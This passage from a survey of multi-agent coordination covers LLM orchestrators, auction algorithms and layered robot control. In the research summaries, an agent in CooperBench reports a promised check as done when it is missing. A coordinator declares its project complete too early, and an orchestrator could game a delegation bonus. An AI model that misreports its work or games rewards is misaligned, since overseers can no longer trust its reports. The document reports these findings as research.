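**Vague briefs.** More detail helps, as Anthropic found with the semiconductor question, but only if it is the right detail. When Cursor told its agents to implement the browser's specifications, they spent time on obscure, rarely used features and neglected speed until the instructions mentioned it. A planner asked for "many tasks" produced only a few, but it produced a much more ambitious plan when asked for 20 to 100.

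A long list of specific steps can make an agent neglect anything that isn't on it. Lin found it more effective to explain the purpose and set firm limits, such as forbidding partial implementations. The worker can then choose its own method, which is useful when the planner hasn't studied the code, as happened at Cognition.

Before settling on separate planners, Cursor tried giving one coordinating agent nine jobs, including planning, research, assigning tasks, reviewing code and deciding when the project was finished. The agent paused at random, stopped workers that were still running, did some of their work itself and declared the project complete too early. Cursor solved most of these problems by taking coding away from the planner and letting it delegate to subplanners.

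Checking can overload a coordinator too. Cursor once had an "integrator" that examined every change from hundreds of workers, and it soon became a bottleneck. In January, Lin wrote that workers could resolve conflicts themselves, so Cursor removed the integrator. By July he had found that workers were bad at this and tended either to overwrite the other worker's change or to abandon their own. The new swarm uses a neutral agent to resolve conflicts, but only conflicting changes have to wait for it.

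**Waiting for the slowest worker.** Anthropic's orchestrator waited for every worker in a group to finish before it continued, and it couldn't redirect them in the meantime. This gets worse as the group grows. If each worker independently has a 5% chance of getting stuck, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

for n workers. That is about 23% for five workers and 64% for 20. Cursor's planners avoid the delay by receiving each report as it arrives and planning the next step immediately. The drawback is that the planner may act on an early result that a later one contradicts. Anthropic expected this kind of system to be faster, but warned that keeping results consistent and containing errors would be harder.

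Cursor had a similar problem when it accepted only changes that were completely correct. A single typo could stop the whole project while many agents rushed to fix it. The company now tolerates a small, steady number of errors, and Lin suggests a final round of repairs before release.

Anthropic put rules in the orchestrator's instructions to stop it from assigning too many workers to simple tasks. A simple factual question gets one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls. A comparison might get two to four workers with 10 to 15 calls each, and complex research might get more than ten workers. Such rules are easy to write and understand, but someone has to anticipate the kinds of question users will ask.

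Instructions may also stop working when the model changes. Cursor wanted to include GPT-5.6 Sol in its SQLite test, but the new model was more sensitive to prompt wording and went into "runaway spirals". The team had no time to rewrite the prompts, so it used GPT-5.5 instead.

### Training the orchestrator

An orchestrator can also learn when to divide a task. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes training an orchestrator to do this with reinforcement learning. In this method, a model attempts many tasks, and training makes the choices that earn high rewards more likely. Creating a worker is one of the orchestrator's possible choices.

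Moonshot trained only the orchestrator. It made the workers from earlier versions of the model and froze them, so they didn't change during training. This avoids the credit assignment problem. If ten workers contribute to a correct answer, some of them may still have done poor work, and rewarding all ten would reinforce their mistakes. With frozen workers, the orchestrator can treat their reports like results from any other tool, and a better score must come from better coordination. To save computation, training began with small models as workers and moved to larger ones later.

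The reward for an answer y to a task x is

r(x, y) = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf(x, y)

where r_perf measures the quality of the result, r_parallel rewards the creation of workers, and r_finish rewards subtasks that workers complete. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the size of the two bonuses.

The first bonus counters what Moonshot calls "serial collapse", in which the orchestrator falls back on doing everything itself. Suppose an untrained orchestrator succeeds 60% of the time alone but only 50% of the time with workers, because it writes poor briefs. If it were rewarded only for success, it would learn to stop delegating and would never get better at it. A bonus of 0.2 for using workers raises the average reward for delegating from 0.5 to 0.7, so the orchestrator keeps delegating and can improve. If its success rate with workers then rises to 75%, delegating earns more than working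 alone even without the bonus.

The orchestrator could collect that bonus by creating dozens of workers with nothing useful to do. The bonus for completed subtasks reduces the incentive to do this, but an orchestrator might still earn both bonuses by creating many trivial subtasks. Moonshot therefore gradually reduced λ₁ and λ₂ to zero, so that by the end of training the reward depended only on the quality of the result.

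Moonshot also limited the time the system could take, measured in "critical steps":

critical steps = Σₜ (S_main(t) + maxᵢ S_sub,i(t))

The number of critical steps in a stage is the orchestrator's own steps plus those of its slowest worker. If the orchestrator takes one step and three workers take 10, 12 and 40, the stage has 41 critical steps, although the agents took 63 steps in total. Adding a fourth worker with a five-step task does not change the critical-step count. Dividing the 40-step task equally between two workers cuts it to 21. The training tasks were too long to finish easily one step at a time, but the prompts never included an instruction to work in parallel.

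On WideSearch, a test of collecting many facts from the web, the trained system was 3 to 4.5 times as fast as a single K2.5 agent at reaching a given score, and its advantage grew as the target score rose. These figures measure time, and a system with many workers can finish sooner while using more computation in total.

Accuracy also improved, from 72.7% to 79.0% on WideSearch and from 60.6% to 78.4% on BrowseComp. However, a single agent that cleared its history when its context filled up scored 74.9% on BrowseComp, which reduces the advantage there from 17.8 percentage points to 3.5. Much of that gain may therefore have come from avoiding an overfull context, which fits Lin's explanation of Cursor's results.

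Independent evidence is limited. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) found no company in its sample other than Moonshot that had publicly described training an orchestrator with reinforcement learning. It also concluded that Moonshot hadn't disclosed enough for others to reproduce the full method.

### Orchestrators in products

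Moonshot released this system as Agent Swarm in January 2026, with up to 100 workers and 1,500 tool calls per task. According to KDnuggets' *I Tried Kimi Agent and Here's What I Found*, the K2.6 version in April raised the limits to 300 workers and more than 4,000 calls. Agent Swarm now also runs on the newer Kimi K3. Moonshot claims K3 is better at large-scale searching but has published no new limits.

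The design suits some of the company's examples better than others. In one, Kimi uses 100 workers to find the top three creators in each of 100 YouTube niches, and a mistake in one niche has little effect on the rest. In another, Kimi's *K2.6 Agent Swarm [Beta]* shows workers writing separate chapters of a 100-page literature review based on 40 papers. Two chapters could easily describe the same paper in conflicting ways, so the orchestrator has more to reconcile at the end.

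Cursor has also moved from experiments to a product. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* reports that developers can run many agents in parallel with Cursor 3. Most companies surveyed in late 2025 were using agents far more cautiously. In that survey, which The Decoder also cites, 68% of agents in regular use completed at most ten steps before a person stepped in.

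## The case for modules that negotiate

An orchestrator works from its modules' reports, which always leave something out. Distributed control loses less information because the modules that hold it make the decisions. A robot arm with a worn joint can decline a heavy job without first describing the joint to a central controller.

Supporters also expect such a system to be more reliable, because no single module's failure should stop the rest. Modules can join or leave while the system runs, since no controller has to update its plan first.

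### The Contract Net

*The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) describes an early design with these aims. The design shares tasks among computers much as a builder hires subcontractors. *Negotiation as a Metaphor for Distributed Problem Solving* (Davis and Smith, 1981) describes such a network as "loosely coupled", meaning that the computers spend most of their time working and little exchanging messages.

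Smith's example is a network that maps vehicle traffic over a large area. Some of its computers have sensors but little processing power, while others have plenty of processing power and no sensors. A computer with a task to give out is the task's *manager*, and a computer that carries it out is a *contractor*. These roles are temporary, and one computer can be the manager of one task and the contractor for another at the same time. Each task goes through four steps:

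1. The manager announces the task. The announcement contains a short description, the conditions for bidding, the information a bid must include and a deadline. In the traffic network, only computers with a sensor in the right area may bid, and they must list their position and sensors.
2. Computers that meet the conditions rank the announcements they have received. A computer that is free bids on the task it ranks highest. Here the sensor computers prefer the nearest manager, to reduce communication problems.
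3. The manager ranks the bids and awards the task. It can do this immediately if a bid is good enough, or wait for the deadline. In this case it chooses several contractors that cover the area with a good mix of sensors.
4. The contractor does the work and reports the result. It can also divide the task and announce the parts, which makes it the manager of those parts.

The managers and the sensor computers each use their own criteria, so the managers don't need a map of every sensor and the sensor computers don't need the managers' plans.

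If a contractor fails, its manager can announce the task again. A new computer can join by listening for announcements and bidding. If it lacks a program the task requires, it can request the program in its bid.

A manager that receives no bids can't tell whether the other computers are busy, unqualified or occupied with tasks they rank higher. Smith's remedy is a special announcement that requires them to reply immediately with the reason. The manager can then wait, relax its conditions or do the work itself. When the network is busy, most announcements would go unanswered, so idle computers advertise their availability instead.

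Under the protocol, a computer can win several contracts at once and carries them out in the order they arrive, so an urgent task may wait behind a trivial one. Letting computers refuse awards would prevent this, but would require more messages. Smith thought the method best suited to problems that divide into fairly independent tasks, each large enough to justify the negotiation.

### Why the order of auctions matters

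Even with independent tasks and honest bids, awarding one task at a time can produce a poor result. Suppose two robots can each take one task, with these costs:

| | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Robot 2 | 2 | 10 |

If the robots bid on task A first, robot 1 wins it with a bid of 1. Only robot 2 is left for task B, with a bid of 10, so the total is 11. The best assignment gives task B to robot 1 and task A to robot 2, for a total of 4.

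Auctioning task B first would have produced the best assignment, but with dozens of tasks it is hard to know the right order beforehand. The possible loss also has no limit. If robot 2's cost for task B were 1,000, the same procedure would give a total of 1,001, while the best total would still be 4. The bids on task A contained no information about how badly suited robot 2 was to task B.

### Rising prices

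The auction algorithm solves this problem by keeping every task open until each robot has one. A robot can lose a task to a later bid and then bid on another. Bertsekas first proposed the method in 1979 and explains it in *The Auction Algorithm for Assignment and Other Network Flow Problems* (1990).

Each task has a price, which starts at zero here. A robot without a task adds each task's price to its own cost and bids on the task with the lowest sum. It raises that task's price by

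increment = second-lowest sum − lowest sum + ε

where ε is a small minimum increment. With ε = 0.25, the example takes three bids:

| Bidder | Cost plus price, task A | Cost plus price, task B | Bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 2 + 0 = 2 | Takes A, raising its price to 1.25 |
| Robot 2 | 2 + 1.25 = 3.25 | 10 + 0 = 10 | Takes A from robot 1, raising its price to 8.25 |
| Robot 1 | 1 + 8.25 = 9.25 | 2 + 0 = 2 | Takes B, raising its price to 7.50 |

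Both robots now have a task, and their costs add up to 4. The prices don't count towards this total. Robot 2's large bid reflects how much worse task B would be for it, and the new price makes robot 1 seek another task.

The minimum increment, ε, prevents endless bidding. Suppose three robots want the same two tasks equally, and a third task is much worse. Without ε, a robot would have no reason to raise the price of one good task above the other, and two robots could keep taking the same task from each other forever. With ε, the prices of the good tasks keep rising until the third task becomes worth taking.

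When the auction ends, each robot has a task whose cost plus price is within ε of the best available to it. For any other task,

cost(own task) + price(own task) ≤ cost(other task) + price(other task) + ε

To compare the result with the best possible assignment, add this up for all n robots, using each robot's task in the best assignment as the "other" one. Every task's price then appears once on each side and cancels out, leaving

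total cost ≤ lowest possible total + nε

With two robots and ε = 0.25, the total cost can be at most 0.5 above the lowest possible. Since all the costs are whole numbers, the total must be the lowest possible. More generally, when costs are whole numbers, the auction finds the best assignment whenever ε is below 1/n, where n is the number of robots.

A smaller ε makes the auction slower. Bertsekas notes that for many problems the number of rounds is roughly proportional to C/ε, where C is the largest value at stake, so cutting ε to a tenth can mean ten times as many rounds. Much of this time goes on price wars, in which robots outbid each other in tiny steps for similar tasks. *New Auction Algorithms for the Assignment Problem and Extensions* (Bertsekas, 2023) deals with these by ε-scaling, which uses a large ε to get approximate prices quickly and then refines them with smaller values of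 ε.

A central controller with all the costs could find the same assignment, but in the auction each robot needs only its own costs and the current prices, and all the robots can calculate their bids at the same time. The guarantee depends on the costs staying fixed, however. If two robots would block each other in a narrow corridor, the cost of one robot's task depends on where the other is going, which this auction can't represent.

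### The delivery robot holds an auction

The hospital robot's modules could use a similar method to choose a move when the corridor is blocked. The route planner announces three options for the next minute: wait, take the detour or return to the charger. It includes facts only it has, such as how much time and charge the detour would use.

The other modules bid by giving each option a penalty, on a scale from 0 to 100 set by the designers. The battery module gives the detour a high penalty because taking it would strand the robot, and the deliveries module gives the charger a high penalty because going there could delay the medicine.

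| | Wait one minute | Take the detour | Return to the charger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 2 | 60 | 0 |
| Deliveries | 5 | 0 | 80 |
| Total | 7 | 60 | 80 |

Waiting has the lowest total, so the robot waits, and the modules bid again a minute later. After nine minutes, any further wait would make the medicine late, so the deliveries module raises its bid against waiting to 80, and the detour now has the lowest total, at 60. This is the plan the central scheduler reached, although neither module had both the charge and the deadline. The route planner only adds up the bids, which any other module could do.

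If each module's bid could name only its favourite option, no module would propose waiting, and the robot would either strand itself or deliver late. The modules also need a common scale for their bids, because if a designer doubled all the battery module's numbers, the robot would return to the charger more often. Methods that use votes instead of numbers have other problems.

### Language-model agents that choose their own work

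*AgentNet* (Yang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) applies some of these ideas to language-model agents. Each agent has a router, which decides what to do with a task, and an executor, which does the work. Both use a language model and a memory of similar past tasks. The router can give the whole task to the executor, forward it unchanged to a better-suited agent, or split it, keeping the parts that match the agent's skills and sending on the rest. A task can't return to an agent that has already handled it, which prevents endless forwarding.

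When an agent splits a task, it passes on its results but not its reasons for the split. This is meant to stop one agent's mistakes from spreading, but it is nearly the opposite of Cognition's advice to share full histories.

The network also changes with experience. Every link between two agents has a weight w, and after a task passes along the link, the system updates it:

new w = α · old w + (1 − α) · S

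S measures how well the task went, and α determines how much the past counts. Suppose a link's weight starts at 1, α is 0.8 and three tasks in a row fail with S = 0. The weight falls to 0.8, then 0.64, then 0.51. If the threshold is 0.6, the system removes the link after the third failure.

AgentNet is only partly distributed, because the system picks the first agent by comparing the task with every agent's skills. This selection doesn't always save work. In one of the paper's examples, three agents forwarded a question about the order of adjectives before a fourth did any work on it.

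With GPT-4o-mini, three AgentNet agents answered 86% of a set of hard reasoning questions correctly. The older MetaGPT framework scored 53%, but another framework, GPTSwarm, also scored 86%. AgentNet had first practised on 627 similar questions. Without this practice it scored 76%, below the 85% of a single agent that answered each question several times and chose its most common answer. The benefit therefore seems to come largely from learning rather than from the lack of a central controller. The paper also claims that AgentNet tolerates faults, but includes no test in which an agent fails. Far stronger models than GPT-4o-mini have appeared since.

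*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, published in February 2026 by the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini, describes a much larger project with an even simpler method. Carlini had 16 Claude Opus 4.6 agents write a C compiler, a program that turns C code into instructions for a processor. The agents had no orchestrator and no way to message each other.

Each agent worked on its own copy of the code. To claim a task, it created a text file in a shared folder and named the file after the task. If two agents claimed the same task, the software that stores the code forced the second to choose another. When an agent finished, it merged in the others' changes, uploaded its own and deleted its task file. A fresh session then started and usually chose whatever problem seemed most obvious.

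Cursor's early agents had also used locks, with poor results, but they all had to wait for one shared file. Carlini's agents had a separate file for each task. Carlini also had large collections of tests, so at first each agent could pick a different failing test to fix.

This stopped working when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel. The kernel was effectively one enormous test, so every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes. As a result, 16 agents were no more useful than one.

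Carlini solved the problem with GCC, an established compiler. His new test used GCC to compile most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and the agents' compiler for the rest. If the kernel failed, the fault had to involve the files compiled by the agents' compiler, and the agent could narrow it down by compiling some of them with GCC instead. This let the agents find different bugs in different files. Some bugs appeared only when two particular files were compiled together, and finding those required another method.

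After two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, which cost just under $20,000, the agents had written about 100,000 lines of code. Their compiler could build a working Linux kernel for three kinds of processor and passed 99% of the tests in most test suites. It still relied on GCC for one step on x86 processors, and GCC produced faster code even with all its optimisations turned off. Towards the end, new features often broke existing ones. Willison reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that the compiler expert Chris Lattner compared it to a competent textbook implementation.

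The project shows that agents can build something large without a controller assigning the tasks. It is weaker evidence that they can organise themselves, because a person wrote the tests, gave some agents special jobs such as removing duplicate code, and redesigned the work when they got stuck. Teaching slides from UT Austin similarly say that the experiment proves agents can work this way, not that 16 agents should be the default. Carlini didn't compare the team with a single agent or an orchestrator, and Anthropic has since released stronger models.

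### Finished work and promises

Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, did compare several arrangements directly, in a study of about 25,000 task runs. The main four were:

- Coordinator: one agent assigns roles to the others, which then work in parallel.
- Sequential: agents work in a fixed order. Each one sees the finished work of those before it, then chooses its own role or declines to take part.
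- Broadcast: all the agents announce what they intend to do, then decide once they have seen the others' intentions.
- Shared: all the agents decide at the same time, using only a record of the roles that agents took in earlier tasks.

Another language model graded the answers on a scale from 0.25 to 1. In a trial with eight GPT-4.1-mini agents, Sequential scored 0.724, Coordinator 0.640, Broadcast 0.510 and Shared 0.503. With 16 agents on multi-stage planning tasks, the Sequential design also beat the Coordinator for all three stronger models:

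| Model | Sequential | Coordinator |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.875 | 0.767 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 0.829 | 0.738 |
| GLM-5 | 0.800 | 0.713 |

The two designs with the most freedom scored lowest, although the paper's title suggests that self-organisation won. Agents in the winning design also had more information, because they could read everything that earlier agents had finished, while the Coordinator's workers ran in parallel and couldn't see each other's work. The study therefore can't separate the effect of removing the coordinator from the effect of working in sequence, which is close to what Cognition recommended in 2025. A coordinator that assigned tasks one at a time might have done just as well. Working in sequence is also slow, since the sixteenth agent has to wait for the other fifteen.

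Dochkina concludes that only strong models benefit from freedom. In a separate test with eight agents, choosing their own roles raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score from 0.574 to 0.594 but lowered GLM-5's from 0.574 to 0.519. The pattern is less clear overall, because both GLM-5 and the fairly weak GPT-4.1-mini did best under the Sequential design, which also lets agents choose their roles. All the tasks were artificial, and no human checked the grades. The study also had no single-agent baseline, so it can't show whether using a team was worthwhile, with or without assigned roles.

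The low score for Broadcast suggests that agents gain little from hearing what others intend to do. Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CooperBench*, found something similar with pairs of coding agents. Each of their 652 tasks gives two agents different features to add to the same program. The features are compatible but usually affect the same parts of the code. The agents can message each other at any time, but each works on a separate copy and can't see the other's changes. A pair succeeds only if the agents' changes merge and the merged code passes the tests for both features.

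Pairs of GPT-5 agents and pairs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded on about 25% of the tasks. A single agent that wrote both features succeeded about twice as often. In a smaller test on 46 evidently easier tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on communication, but taking the messages away made no significant difference to their success. Messages did reduce conflicting edits. Pairs that began with a plan had conflicts in 29.4% of cases, compared with 51.5% for the others, and naming exact files and line numbers also helped. But two agents can agree on who edits which lines and still write code that doesn't work together. In one case, the agents divided the lines successfully but never discussed what values their code should use.

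Khatua and colleagues read 50 failures to find the causes. In 42%, one agent had explained its plan clearly, but the other carried on as if that work wouldn't exist. In 32%, an agent broke a commitment. One agent, for example, promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported that it was done, but the check was missing from the merged code. The remaining 26% were communication failures, such as unanswered questions.

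Separate copies made these failures more likely, because an agent could not check its partner's promises. Carlini's agents could at least download each other's finished code. Some successful pairs in CooperBench partly solved this by making commitments so specific that they left little to interpret, but this was rare. Models stronger than GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are now available, so current pairs may do better than 25%.

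### Deferring to the best member

Agents that share all their arguments can still make poor use of them. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of four agents that discussed problems for four rounds and then adopted the majority answer. In one exercise, each team imagined it had crash-landed on the Moon and ranked 15 items by their importance for survival. One agent received NASA's expert reasoning about the items, and the team was scored on how far its ranking was from NASA's.

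On average, the teams' error was 78.7% larger than the expert's own. Telling the teams which agent was the expert didn't help, and their error was then 81.8% larger than the expert's. In a similar exercise about a fire at sea, the figures were 55.6% when the teams weren't told and 58.6% when they were. According to earlier research the paper cites, human teams usually match their expert once they know who it is.

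The transcripts suggest a reason. In one discussion, the expert explained that a heater wasn't important because the landing site was in sunlight and the spacesuits controlled their own temperature. Another agent acknowledged these points but proposed a compromise that moved the heater up the list. In the Moon exercise, teams that compromised more did worse, and teams whose other members deferred to the expert did better. Larger teams also did worse, because each extra member reduced the expert's influence.

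The same habit gave the teams some protection against sabotage. When the researchers told one agent to sabotage the ranking, the team's result hardly changed, although no group can reach reliable agreement if too many of its members are faulty. These exercises used two small, older models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini.

Pappu and colleagues also tested stronger models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 100 questions from each of five standard tests. Their summary gives losses of 6.3% to 41.1% compared with the best member. In this case, however, "best member" means a different agent for each question, chosen with knowledge of the right answers. The comparison with the best single model is much closer:

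| Test | Team, not told the expert | Team, told the expert | Best single model | Best agent for each question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 86.0% | 86.0% | 86.5% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 76.0% | 83.0% | 78.0% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA | 51.0% | 60.0% | 52.0% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (text only) | 28.0% | 36.0% | 29.0% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 | 63.0% | 75.0% | 73.5% | 79.0% |

Teams that weren't told which member was the expert scored slightly below the best single model on four tests and well below it on MATH-500. Teams that were told beat the best single model on every test except MMLU Pro, so the stronger models could make some use of an expert. But in a real system, the best agent for a particular question is rarely known in advance. If it were, the system could skip the discussion and ask that agent directly. On Humanity's Last Exam, this would have scored 47.5%, compared with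 the team's 36%.

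## The case for layers that work at different speeds

Neither a scheduler nor an auction helps much when a nurse steps out from behind a bed in front of a robot. Both compare options before the robot acts, and a robot moving at 1 metre per second travels another metre for every second the comparison takes. A hierarchy can leave braking to a fast, simple layer that doesn't wait for the comparison.

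### Plans that go out of date

Until about 1985, most researchers built mobile robots around a cycle called *sense-plan-act*. The robot turned its sensor readings into a model of its surroundings, used the model to plan a sequence of actions, and carried them out. Gat (1998), in *On Three-Layer Architectures*, points out that information flowed through these stages in only one direction. Researchers treated carrying out the plan as the easy part, much like running a computer program.

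Planning takes time, and the world can change before the plan is ready. If the planner needs three seconds and a trolley rolls into the corridor after one, the robot gets a plan for an empty corridor. A step can also have an unexpected result. A robot that misses a doorway and then carries out the next instruction, "go forward five metres", will drive into a wall. Gat calls this "running researcher syndrome", because someone has to chase the robot and press its emergency stop.

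A faster planner would reduce both problems. Gat accepts that a planner could control a robot directly if it were fast enough compared with how quickly the surroundings change. When he wrote, nobody had built a planner that fast for realistic surroundings.

### Subsumption and the robot Allen

Brooks (1986), in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, proposed dividing the controller by behaviour. Each layer connects sensors to motors, so the robot can run as soon as its lowest layer works. Engineers test that layer thoroughly and then add others on top without changing it. Brooks called this a *subsumption architecture* because a higher layer can take over (subsume) the role of a lower one.

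He tested it on a robot called Allen, which had a ring of 12 sonar sensors that measured distance by timing echoes. Allen had three layers:

- The lowest layer kept the robot away from objects. It treated each echo as a force pushing the robot away, with a strength that fell with the square of the distance, and moved the robot in the direction of the total force. A separate reflex stopped the robot if something was directly ahead.
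- The middle layer chose a new random heading about every ten seconds and combined it with the push from nearby obstacles.
- The top layer looked for a distant open space and steered towards it.

A higher layer takes control through *suppression*, in which its message replaces the normal input to a lower module for a set time. If the higher layer fails or takes too long, the suppression ends and the lower layers control the robot again. Allen may wander while it waits for a late decision, but it can still avoid a collision.

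The robot Allen spent a few hours moving around a laboratory and a machine room without hitting anything, although Brooks notes that the moving obstacles were deliberately slow. When people walked in front of it, it took a detour but still reached its goal. Two people could also herd it through a doorway.

Long-term goals were harder. The top layer sent a heading, but the obstacle-avoiding module altered it, and the top layer received no message about the change. It had to monitor the wheels' movement to work out what the lower layers had done, and then send corrections (*Elephants Don't Play Chess*, Brooks, 1990).

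A faulty sonar reading could also place the goal behind a wall. Allen would approach the wall until the pull of the goal roughly balanced the push of the obstacle, and stop. After a few seconds, another module would detect that the robot was idle and start a search for a new open space. Allen would move again, but it would have given up its original goal. That is acceptable for a robot that explores, but not for one that has to take medicine to a particular ward.

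A later subsumption robot, Herbert, was built to find and collect drink cans in an office. Gat found no record of it completing the whole task flawlessly. He suspects the architecture has no good way to manage complexity, and cites experiments by Hartley and Pipitone in which higher layers interfered with the internal workings of lower ones, so a small change to a lower layer could force a redesign of the whole controller. Hartley and Pipitone also found situations in which a lower layer should have overridden a higher one, but the fixed priorities didn't allow it.

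Subsumption is only partly hierarchical in the sense used here. Its higher layers replace signals instead of setting goals, and the clocks in Brooks's robots all ran at about the same rate, usually one tick every 0.04 seconds.

### Controller, sequencer and deliberator

In 1989, a small robot called Tooth collected foam coffee cups and brought them back to a light. Its higher layers gave advice to the lower ones instead of overriding them, and the robot ran dozens of trials without failing. But its task was easier than Herbert's, and its builders couldn't give it a new task without rewriting its program.

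At least three groups, working largely independently, solved this problem at about the same time, and all of them arrived at three layers. Gat calls these the controller, the sequencer and the deliberator. He uses "controller" only for the bottom layer, which is a narrower meaning than the one used here.

The bottom layer runs simple feedback loops, such as one that keeps the robot at a fixed distance from a wall. Each pass through a loop has to finish within a short, fixed time. The sequencer chooses which loops to run and responds when one goes wrong. It can keep records of what has happened, but does no long searches. The deliberator handles slow calculations, such as planning a route, and the sequencer may switch loops several times before a calculation finishes.

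Gat explains the division in terms of memory. Stored information can go out of date, so the bottom layer keeps very little and deletes it quickly. But a robot with no memory has to rely entirely on its current sensor readings. Sonar can miss a smooth wall because the sound bounces away at an angle, even if the robot detected the same wall a moment earlier. The sequencer therefore stores information about the past, and only the deliberator makes predictions about the future.

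The bottom layer also has to detect its own failures. Gat thinks engineers can't write behaviours that always work on a real robot, but can design them to detect when they have failed, so that the sequencer can try something else. A message that the way was blocked would have been far more useful to Allen's top layer than a record of wheel movements.

Gat's main example is Alfred, a robot that entered a contest in 1993. In one event, each robot received a map of a maze, but not its starting position, and had to find and deliver a coffee pot. Alfred's bottom layer followed the walls, while its sequencer recorded each turn. The deliberator compared the turns with the map until they matched only one place, and then planned routes from there. Alfred was the only robot to complete the event, although someone had to tell it when a coffee pot was near because it had no sensor that could detect one.

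One person wrote all the contest-specific code in three days. Gat argues that this was possible because the layers let very simple algorithms perform a complex task. The deliberator, for example, just searched every possibility in a small maze.

The boundaries between layers were not strict. Alfred's response to a collision belonged in the sequencer, but its builders put it in the bottom layer because the motors were already under strain by the time the robot detected the impact. One contest is weak evidence for an architecture, and Gat says the design rules come from experience, not theory. Several groups independently reached almost the same design, which is more persuasive.

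### The Real-time Control System

The most fully developed hierarchy, the Real-time Control System (RCS), is older than subsumption. James Albus and his colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology developed it from the 1970s onwards. They first used it to control laboratory robot arms, and later versions controlled machine tools, mail-handling equipment and driverless vehicles.

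Every unit in the mature version of RCS has the same four functions. It processes sensor readings, maintains a model of its part of the world, evaluates the costs, benefits and risks of possible actions, and generates commands for the units below. It also sends status reports and processed sensor information to the units above.

Albus, in *A Reference Model Architecture for Computational Intelligence*, says that the main difference between the layers is the bandwidth of their control loops, which is roughly how quickly they can respond. A version for military vehicles has seven levels:

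| Level | How far ahead it plans | What it plans |
|---|---|---|
| Servo | 0.05 seconds | Output to each motor |
| Primitive | 0.5 seconds | Steering and speed |
| Subsystem | 5 seconds | Paths clear of obstacles |
| Vehicle | 50 seconds | Tasks involving an object of interest |
| Section | 10 minutes | Tasks involving nearby objects |
| Platoon | 2 hours | Tasks involving distant objects |
| Battalion | 24 hours | The day's schedule |

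Each level plans 10 to 12 times as far ahead as the one below, in less detail. The servo level updates its output every 5 milliseconds and plans ten updates ahead. A plan for the full 24 hours in steps of 5 milliseconds would need 17,280,000 steps. If each of the seven levels divided its plan into ten steps, the hierarchy would have only 70 steps to plan at any one time.

RCS also resolves conflicts earlier than subsumption does. In Allen, several layers produced movement commands, and the wiring determined which one reached the motors. In RCS, a command from a higher level selects the lower unit's behaviour before that unit acts, so fewer conflicting commands arise.

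Designing the layers takes a lot of preparation. For a vehicle that drives on public roads, engineers start with training manuals and expert drivers, and break each task into smaller ones. They then specify which unit handles each command, which events should change its behaviour, and how far away it must detect the relevant objects. The many applications show that engineers can make this work, but give little evidence about whether a simpler design would have done as well.

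### The delivery robot in three layers

The hospital robot could use a smaller hierarchy. For example, its bottom layer might run 100 times a second, its middle layer once a second, and its top layer once a minute or whenever it receives a report of a problem.

When the nurse steps out, the bottom layer detects an object ahead and brakes. At 1 metre per second, the robot travels at most 1 centimetre between checks, so it stops within 1 centimetre plus its braking distance. The bottom layer doesn't need the deadline or the battery charge to decide this. Once she has passed, the robot continues towards the same target, and the top layer doesn't need a message about her.

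The robot takes longer to deal with the parked beds. The bottom layer stops the robot, and the middle layer looks for a gap. After ten seconds without finding one, the middle layer reports that the corridor is blocked. The top layer then produces the same plan as the central scheduler and tells the robot to wait before taking the detour. During the wait, the bottom layer can still move the robot aside for a stretcher.

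A single controller no longer has to divide its time between conflicts over braking and conflicts over the route. The top layer still has to resolve the conflict between battery needs and deliveries, and could use either a scheduler or an auction. The hierarchy only determines how much time that layer has to do it.

### When the fast layer counts as settled

Different speeds also make a system easier to analyse. Engineers use *singular perturbation theory* for this, and write the system as two equations:

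dx/dt = f(x, z)

ε · dz/dt = g(x, z)

Here x is the slow state, such as the robot's position, and z is the fast state, such as its wheel speed. The small number ε represents the reaction time of the fast layer. The second equation can be written as dz/dt = g(x, z)/ε. Dividing by a small number makes the rate of change large, so z moves quickly until g(x, z) is close to zero.

If h(x) is the value of z at which g(x, z) = 0, the designer of the slow layer can use that value in place of z:

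dx/dt = f(x, h(x))

The slow layer's designer can now ignore the wheels. When the layer commands a speed of half a metre per second, the designer can treat the command as if it took effect immediately.

This shortcut is valid only if the functions f and g are smooth and the settled value h(x) is clearly separate from any other value at which g is zero. When x is held fixed, z must return to h(x) after a disturbance, and at a reasonable rate for every x. z must also start close enough to h(x) to be drawn towards it, and ε must be small enough. The error in x is then at most roughly proportional to ε over any fixed period. For the shortcut to hold indefinitely, the simplified slow system must also be stable.

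"Small enough" depends on how forcefully the slow layer acts. Suppose the slow layer keeps the robot on the centre line of a corridor, and x is the distance from that line. It commands a sideways speed of −kx, where the *gain* k determines the strength of the correction. Position is the accumulated total of speed, which makes it what engineers call an integrator. The command reaches the wheels through two lags of ε seconds each:

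dx/dt = z₂

ε · dz₁/dt = −kx − z₁

ε · dz₂/dt = z₁ − z₂

If the lags are ignored, z₂ = −kx and therefore dx/dt = −kx. The robot then returns to the line for any positive gain, and a higher gain always gets it there sooner. With the lags included, the solutions are built from terms of the form eˢᵗ, where s satisfies

ε²s³ + 2εs² + s + k = 0

The Routh–Hurwitz test, a standard check of whether all such terms die away, requires 2ε to be greater than ε²k. Dividing both sides by ε gives the condition

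εk < 2

| Lag ε | Gain k | εk | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 seconds | 10 | 0.1 | Returns to the line without crossing it |
| 0.1 seconds | 10 | 1 | Swings across the line, with each full cycle about 36% as large as the last |
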